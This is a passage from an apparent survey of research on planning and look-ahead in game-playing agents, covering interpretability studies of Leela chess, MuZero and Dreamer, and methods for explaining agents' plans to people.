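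Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. In this research, a "move" is one side's move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's again. The researchers kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

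- A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. The first condition removes positions that rules of thumb can solve. The second makes it likely that any line of play Leela represents is the recorded one.

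In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture opens the file in front of Black's king, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, White would just lose the knight. A network that looks ahead should therefore use information about h4 when it selects the knight move to g6.

### Replacing the activations of one square

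Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model has a list of numbers for each piece of text, while Leela has a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information between squares. The final score of a move depends only on the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves at the squares involved in those moves.

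They tested this with activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability p of the correct move.
2. Make a copy of the board with one small change that spoils the correct move, such as an added pawn. In the example, the change is on h6, between the rook's destination and the king.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
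4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, substitute the saved activations. Let the later layers continue as usual.
5. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), have fallen. Repeat for every square and every layer.

A large fall means the network was using information stored at that place. The result depends on how the board is changed, because a drastic change would alter activations everywhere. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes and chose one that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely affected the small network. Such a change should matter much more to a player who looks ahead than to one who judges a position by how it looks.

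In the example, h6 matters most in the early layers, because it is the only square where the two boards differ. In the late layers, g6 matters most, because the output reads the knight move's score from there. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

The averages over all the puzzles show the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

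### How information gets from h4 to g6

Information at h4 can affect the knight move's score only if it reaches one of the knight's squares. One of the network's 360 attention heads, L12H12, often carries it to g6. A head has a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that brings information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The network probably has other routes, since removing the single weight lowered the odds by less in most puzzles.

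Some heads have weights that follow the way a piece moves. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by eye. If the network works out what a rook could do from h4 before it gets there, it might use the rook heads to pass information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. The researchers tested this on puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. In the heads for the piece that would make the third move, they blocked information leaving that piece's destination square. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network works out consequences, because the heads that matter match a piece that has not yet reached the square.

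The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's destination. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = h_yᵀ M h_1

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h_1 is the list at the first move's destination, and M is a learned matrix. The probe picks the square with the highest score, which in the example should be h4. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. A probe of the same kind reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not doing most of the work itself.

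### What the tests leave open

These results are strong evidence that Leela's choice of move depends on information about a later move. They don't fully meet the first section's definition of a causally represented plan, which requires the agent's actions to change to match an edited plan. Jenner and colleagues made the correct move less likely, but they did not write a different third move into the network and check whether the network then chose a first move to prepare for it. Bush and colleagues did the equivalent in Sokoban when they made an agent take the longer route.

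Leela also has no memory that carries a plan from one move to the next. After Black takes the knight, the network finds the rook move in a new pass.

The network may instead recognise the whole combination. A strong human player may know this type of sacrifice by sight, including the square where the rook will land. The comparison with the small network rules out patterns that a small network can learn, but a network with about 100 million parameters could have learned many more.

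The filtering limits how widely the result applies because it selected positions where look-ahead was likely. This is reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, but the experiments can't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%, where removing the single weight in L12H12 even had less effect than removing all its other weights.

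### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to puzzles with lines of five and seven moves. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move landed on the same square as the player's third, and almost absent when the player's fifth move landed on the same square as the opponent's fourth.

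The same rule held two moves earlier. The third move's destination mattered most when the second move landed on the first move's square. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some of these puzzles. Cruz concludes that the network has one general mechanism that works at several distances, rather than a separate one for each. A few types of puzzle did not fit the rule.

At the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes the present move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's third after the current one. The estimate of the limit is rough because there were only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. Even so, Leela seems to look only a few turns ahead in a single pass, in a game that can last dozens. This fits the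 critics' claim that look-ahead is short better than their claim that there is none.

Jenner and colleagues studied positions with one clearly best line, so they could not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met these and other conditions. If we call the lines A and B, patching the destination square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa.

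This is good evidence that the network represents later moves on both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of B's first move will tend to raise that of A's. Each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles, and Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

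### Puzzles solved and then lost

Leela can find the right move partway through a pass and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues discovered this by calculating which move the network would output if it stopped early. They ran the layers normally up to a chosen point, set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy output. This method, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models.

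The moves chosen by the early layers are weak but not random. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the Elo rating (a standard measure of chess strength) was 609 for the first layer, 1,082 for layer 10 and 2,268 for the whole network.

The researchers found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The final output was correct on 23,601 other puzzles that passed similar filters. The table shows one forgotten puzzle, in which Black can sacrifice the queen to force checkmate. Layer numbers start at 0.

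| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (correct) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The network plays the retreat to c8, which loses. When the researchers played each move and ran the network on the resulting position, its value output gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and a 0.3% chance after the retreat. The value output was higher for the correct move in 97% of forgotten puzzles.

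An early layer can favour the correct move without any look-ahead. In the example, the network already gives the capture 46% after one layer, when it can hardly have calculated a checkmate. Early layers tend to favour captures, and the correct move happens to be one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the example, removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still supported the capture, but not strongly enough to determine the move.

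Another test measured how often the early solution depended on look-ahead. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice just before the last layer. Removing the single weight displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers removed the head's other 4,095 weights. The 29.9% is a minimum for the share that depended on look-ahead, because information can take other routes. The test does not show how many of the other early solutions came from simpler preferences, such as favoring captures.

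### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used scores for features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. For each layer, they calculated

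Δc = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much that move changes the score for feature c. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, the result is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. In ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

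The researchers then altered the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random alterations helped much less.

The experiment shows that reducing the network's caution often restores the right move, but it is less conclusive about why the network lost that move. Most of these puzzles reward sacrifices, so almost anything that makes the network play more boldly should help. Reducing caution also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The preference for safety is probably a major cause of the lost moves, but the researchers have not traced how the network produces it.

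That preference seems to be a learned habit that works in most games but fails in some unusual positions. The last layer raises the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268, so it must improve far more moves than it spoils. The training target also favored the right answers. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Like the Atari agents, the network fails to transfer what it learned, but its look-ahead is still working when it fails. With enough search, the full engine still finds the right move.

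The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they tested the causes in only one.

### A plan that does not explain the move

In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, Leela's middle layers represent a line that starts with a capture on f1 and leads to checkmate, but the network retreats its queen instead because its late layers favor safer moves. An engineer who correctly read the line from the middle layers would still wrongly predict the capture, because explaining the move by the checkmate that follows leaves out the effect of the late layers.

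An intervention alone would not have prevented the mistake. Removing the weight in L12H12 lowers the probability of the capture, so the look-ahead does affect the output, but the network does not play the capture. To explain the move it does play, the engineer would also have to show that the planned line outweighs everything else that contributes to the decision in that position.

Bad moves are just as hard to interpret. Leela may miss a forced checkmate even though it looked ahead. In many forgotten puzzles, it did look ahead and had the right move until the last layers. An agent that makes such mistakes may therefore already be able to plan, and the remedy may be to change how the network weighs its options rather than to add a planner.

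## MuZero and Dreamer: agents that plan with a learned model

Garnelo and colleagues blamed many of deep reinforcement learning's weaknesses on agents' lack of a model of their environment. MuZero and Dreamer both learn such a model and are designed to plan with it, so researchers don't have to search the network for signs of planning. If Garnelo and colleagues were right, these agents should look further ahead than model-free ones, cope better with altered tasks and be easier to explain.

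### How MuZero chooses an action

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a simulator that contained the exact rules of chess, shogi or Go. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state.
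- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value.

Before each real action, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. It adds one hidden state at a time, in rounds called simulations, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages:

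1. **Selection.** The search starts from the present and follows branches already in the tree. At each hidden state it takes the action with the highest score, Q + 1.25 · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N). Here Q is the average value found so far beyond that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P is the policy's probability for the action, N is the number of earlier visits to it, and ΣN is the number of visits to all the actions at that point. (The full formula has another term, which hardly matters in searches of this size.)
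2. **Expansion.** When the search reaches an action it has not tried, the dynamics function computes the reward and the new hidden state, and the prediction function supplies a policy and value for that state.
3. **Backup.** The program adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and updates the averages and visit counts on the way back.

Suppose "up" has P = 0.7, Q = 0.5 and seven visits, while "down" has P = 0.3, Q = 0.6 and two visits. The scores are 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/8 ≈ 0.83 and 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/3 ≈ 0.98, so the next simulation explores "down". Early simulations mostly explored "up" because the policy gave it a higher probability, but the values have begun to outweigh that. After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its visit count.

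To train the three functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model forward for five steps along the actions the agent took. It then adjusts the functions to better predict the rewards, the later returns and the share of visits each action received in the search. Training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board or a screen. An observer can read the actions, visit counts, rewards and values from the search tree, but the positions are lists of numbers with no required meaning.

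### How deep the search goes

MuZero's search tree is shallow compared with its discount horizon. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero agents on five games. They report that searches of 50 simulations in Pong reached an average depth of 15 steps, which is one second of play at the usual 15 decisions a second. The discount factor was 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of 333 steps, or 22 seconds. In Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, searches of 400 simulations also reached an average depth of 15, and an average depth of 30 took more than 10,000 simulations.

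Extra search helps much more in some games than in others. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it played as well as AlphaZero, which had the true rules. In Atari, where the policy already played well without search, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, compared different uses of search in MuZero. They trained it on eight tasks: two Atari games, Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pac-Man), Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board and three simulated control tasks. Some versions used the full search only to produce training targets, some only to choose actions during training, and some for both. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is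 the score of the full agent.

| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (the model looks one step ahead to produce targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Producing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training, because the policy had learned from its results. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

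The researchers also limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps during training, kept the number of simulations constant, and tested the resulting policies without search. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but even in Go and Sokoban a depth of 2 gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deep trees made the policy worse.

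An agent that searches only two steps ahead can learn a much longer strategy because each search ends in value estimates that earlier training has already improved. The results of many short searches accumulate, much as values spread back through the corridor of 1,000 rooms. Most of the apparent foresight of an agent that plans explicitly may therefore come from training, as it does in a model-free agent.

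Planning also doesn't help an agent find rewards it has never encountered. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, MuZero scored 0, while R2D2, a model-free agent, scored 2,061 and people averaged 4,753. A likely reason is that MuZero's model learns about rewards from the agent's own experience, so until the agent finds one, the model can't guide the search toward it.

### Search in unfamiliar situations

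Planning should be most useful when a task changes, so Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply with more.

A faulty model was only part of the problem. Replacing the learned model with the game's real simulator made search more helpful, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. The search still relied on the learned policy and values, which had not transferred.

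Another experiment shows how much the search depends on the policy. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on those the policy favours. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations were enough to try each action once, but choosing the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy. The value estimates were probably least accurate for actions the agent rarely took, so some bad actions received very high estimates.

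The learned model has the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined agents trained on Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. It compared the total reward the model predicted for sequences of actions with the reward those actions earned. The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for sequences no longer than those used in training, and were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

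This matters because a planner has to recognise policies better than its current one. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when He and colleagues used them to evaluate the better policies the same agents learned later. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect accuracy for the policy that collected the data, but not for other policies. It shows that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a variant of MuZero's training loss also makes the model better at predicting that policy's value.

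He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support planning from scratch by removing the policy's guidance and replacing the value estimates with random continuations inside the model. The search failed completely in Breakout and the spacecraft task, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning improved on the policy alone in the two simpler tasks but not in Breakout. The policy evidently saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

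These experiments suggest that a model and a planner are not enough for transfer. Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network did adapt to altered versions of Breakout, but it planned with rules about objects. MuZero's model has no such rules built in, and it is trained to be accurate only on the kind of play MuZero has already produced.

### Turning hidden states into pictures

To find out what the hidden states in MuZero's search tree represent, Guei and colleagues trained a decoder alongside the agent to reconstruct the board or screen from each one. Agents trained with the decoder played about as well as those trained without it.

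In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurry after 20. In Atari, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner, and the imagined games drifted from the real ones after five steps, the length used in training. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compares hidden states more directly, in a task where a car has to climb a hill, by plotting the states MuZero computes from real observations beside those it reaches by running its model forward from the first observation.

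One decoded Gomoku tree contained impossible positions. In one branch, a player put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the start of the tree, and it doesn't stop the search when an imagined game ends. The second mistake did little harm, because the value estimate still indicated a win for Black. In tests on 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended.

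MuZero's search averages many value estimates, which helps explain how it plays well with a faulty model. In Go, estimates that were too high partly cancelled others that were too low. But averaging has limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations, while in Go and Gomoku they kept rising.

The decoder's pictures need to be interpreted as carefully as a probe's output. In Breakout, the decoder often failed to show the ball, even when reconstructing the current screen. Yet the agent scored 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball, so the hidden state probably contained information about the ball in a form the decoder didn't recover. Training the decoder also shapes the hidden states, so those of an ordinary MuZero agent, which is trained without a decoder, may be harder to read.

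### Dreamer's imagined sequences

Dreamer uses its model to train a policy rather than to choose each action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each observation into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the game continues. Unlike MuZero's model, it also learns to reconstruct the observation, and the agent's performance depends heavily on this reconstruction.

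The policy learns from imagined play. The program takes a state from recorded experience, the policy picks an action, and the world model predicts what follows. After 16 steps, the program uses a value estimate in place of all later rewards, as OpenAI Five did at the end of its 16-step gradient window. The imagined sequences consist of compact states rather than images, which saves so much computation that the previous version could run 2,500 of them at once on a single graphics processor, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020).

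DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a series of easier training tasks. A player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items by gathering materials and making tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. At 20 steps a second, that is 24,000 steps, or 1,500 times the length of the sequences DreamerV3 imagines. The table compares DreamerV3's horizons with MuZero's.

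| Quantity | MuZero in Atari | DreamerV3 in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sequences in training | 5 steps, 0.3 seconds | 16 steps, 0.8 seconds |
| Built-in look-ahead for each action | About 15 steps, 1 second (Pong) | None |
| Discount horizon | 333 steps, 22 seconds | 333 steps, 17 seconds |
| Longest game | 27,000 steps, 30 minutes | 36,000 steps, 30 minutes |

With γ = 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³², so the diamond can hardly have guided the agent's first actions. Rewards for earlier items provide nearer goals. If the 12 items were evenly spaced, each would be 2,000 steps from the last, and a reward at that distance would have a weight of 0.002, which is small but enough to matter when there is no nearer reward. Every DreamerV3 agent that the researchers trained in Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million training steps, though not necessarily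 in every game.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, without playing the game during training. The task took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, or 60 discount horizons at the same γ of 0.997. The policy first learned to imitate the recorded actions and then improved through imagined play, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. The recordings probably supplied much of the long-term strategy, so the result is only weak evidence that an agent can learn such a strategy through imagined play alone.

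People can watch Dreamer's imagined sequences as video. Dreamer 4's videos show blocks breaking and the player using tools and crafting tables, so engineers can check whether the model has learned the game's mechanics. But the videos show what the policy trained on, not any lookahead it did before a particular action. The policy network may have learned to look ahead internally, as the Sokoban networks did, but testing this would require the same kind of probes and interventions.

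### What a search tree explains

MuZero's search tree gives anyone explaining its choices a record of the actions the search tried, the continuations it followed and the value of each. Researchers had to work hard to extract this kind of information from Sokoban networks. The tree also affects MuZero's choice of action by design. If an engineer lowers the values of the states that follow "up", the search visits "up" less often and MuZero becomes less likely to choose it.

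The search tree still leaves much of the agent's choice unexplained. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and every path is 15 steps long, then at γ = 0.997 those steps supply only 1 − 0.997¹⁵ ≈ 4% of the discounted return. The value estimates at the ends of the paths supply the other 96%. An engineer can report that "up" had a higher value than "down", but explaining why usually requires explaining the value network, which is as opaque as DQN's.

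The tree is also least reliable for explaining why the agent didn't do something else, which people often ask. An action to which the policy gives a low probability may get no visits in 50 simulations, and then the tree contains no reason for rejecting it. If the action does get a few visits, they rely on the part of the model that He and colleagues found least accurate.

An engineer can at least check how much the search contributed to a decision by comparing the chosen action with the one the policy favoured before the search. If they differ, the values in the tree show what changed the choice. If they agree, as they probably do for most actions in games where search adds little, the tree may only confirm a preference the policy learned in training.

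## Explaining an agent's plan to a person

Researchers can now decode parts of some agents' plans, but other people may not understand the result. A useful explanation should help a person do something, such as predict the agent's next move, notice a fault in the agent or learn from it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help in each of these ways, with mixed results.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

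In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human experts might not know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported many familiar chess concepts in the program's network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

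Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search provided a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that a direction v in the network's activations represented it. If z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one, v has to satisfy

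v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t

They chose the v with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of its entries to zero. An all-zero v would also satisfy the condition, so the program has to exclude it. For concepts that a good line avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters:

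- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether v was easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

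"Novel" therefore means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Players may have had some of these ideas before, and many of the concepts combine known ideas in unusual ways.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

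| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. In one line, White then gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and gets the better position, but would be losing without the pawn on h6. The reason for AlphaZero's first move appears only several moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

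The study is too small to measure the benefit precisely, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Given these results, and because scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3.

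The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's positions with random ones from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped separate learning a concept from learning to expect surprises. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that in the last stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

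The grandmasters studied lines of play from the search, and the directions in the network's activations served only to find and group the puzzles. It is less clear whether AlphaZero chooses its moves because of these concepts. In the 2023 version, strengthening the direction for a known strategic theme made the network solve more puzzles on that theme. This supports the method but is only indirect evidence about the new concepts.

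### Recording what an agent expects

People usually want to know what an agent expects to happen. AlphaZero's search produces lines of play that they can study, but an agent such as DQN produces only Q-values, which don't contain this information. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people look for explanations in terms of goals rather than the input features that affected an action.

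*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that it is impossible, in general, to recover an agent's expected future from its value function after training. In the paper's example, an agent first moves up or down, which earns nothing. The best next action from either place earns 2 and ends the game. Without discounting, the starting position has a value of 2 whichever way the agent goes. Two agents could therefore have the same value estimate for the starting position but expect different futures.

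Yau and colleagues conclude that no explanation of this kind is possible after training if a task has more than one optimal policy. Their example supports only a narrower claim, that a value estimate alone does not determine the future. The example does not cover the network's activations, from which researchers have decoded the Sokoban agents' future moves. Anyone with the trained policy and an accurate simulator can also run the agent in simulation to see what it does next.

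But what an agent does may differ from what its value estimates assume. To capture those assumptions, Yau and colleagues record a "belief map" during training. For each situation s and action a, the map H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to visit every situation and take every action afterwards, with later visits discounted. After each step to a new situation s′, the program makes the correction

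H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

where 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current situation and action and zeros elsewhere, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. This is temporal-difference learning with visits in place of rewards. If the program stores both H and the Q-values in tables that start at zero, then multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by the reward for that situation and action, and adding up the results, always gives the Q-value exactly.

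In the example, the map for "up" contains a 1 for moving up and a 1 for the best action that follows. The rewards for these two actions are 0 and 2, so the total is 2. The map for "down" gives the same total but has its ones in different places, so a person can tell the two futures apart from the maps but not from the values.

The maps can also reveal why an agent plays badly. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card.

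The method works best on small problems. Taxi, one of the test games, has 500 situations and six actions, so a complete set of maps has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. For deep networks, the researchers trained a second network to approximate the map, so the map is no longer guaranteed to match the Q-values. They suggest recording a few human concepts instead of every situation, so that a chess move could be explained as leading to a pinned knight.

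A belief map explains what the agent's values are based on, but not what the agent computes when it acts. It is not a plan in the sense of the first section, for two reasons. It adds up visits over time, so it doesn't preserve their order. The agent also never uses the map, so editing it would not change the agent's behaviour.

"Expected outcomes" would be a more accurate name for the contents of the map than "intended outcomes", the term Yau and colleagues use. Under the test for intention that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose that a robot surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies. Withholding surgery would not have been as good as operating even if it had been guaranteed to kill the patient, so the robot did not intend the death.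 A belief map would include both the possible death and the possible recovery, without showing which the robot was trying to achieve.

### Predicting an agent's next five actions

One way to test whether information about an agent is useful is to see whether it helps predict the agent's actions. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran this test on four Sokoban agents: MuZero, DRC, a version of IMPALA without memory, and Thinker, which learns for itself how to use a world model for planning. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

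Given only the board and the current action, the predictor got MuZero's next five actions all right 40% of the time. When it also received the most-visited line in MuZero's search tree, this rose to 87%. If errors at different steps were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. MuZero searches again before every move and can depart from its earlier plan, but evidently it doesn't often do so within five steps. Thinker's plans improved predictions by about as much.

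The activations of DRC and IMPALA gave moderate improvements. The gain for DRC is not good evidence of a plan, because IMPALA, which is usually poor at tasks that require planning, also showed a gain. As with the OpenAI Five decoders, the activations may just be a more convenient summary of the situation. The comparison may also underestimate DRC, because Chung and colleagues trained their agents for 25 million steps, while Guez and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for a billion or more. Still, the result shows that a plan in a search tree is much easier to use than whatever is in the activations.

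The researchers also trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran a copy of each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the resulting simulation to the predictor. When the world model was accurate, the predictor did even better with these simulations than with MuZero's plans.

They then made the world model less accurate in three ways: by shrinking it, by making the real game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, and by displaying the character slightly away from its true position. These changes generally reduced the accuracy of action predictions more with simulation than with plans. In a faulty simulation, an agent can reach boards unlike any it saw in training and behave oddly, much like the Atari agents in altered games. A search can still produce a useful plan from a faulty model if the model's rewards and values are about right.

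Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a marked square within five moves. The mark did not affect the reward, and the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these predictions, probably because the networks did not need to represent the mark. This matters because people may ask about things that the designers left out of the reward, such as whether a self-driving car will run a red light. An accurate simulation can predict this, and someone might then be able to stop the car in time, but the simulation would not explain why the car was about to run the light.

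### What people learn from explanations

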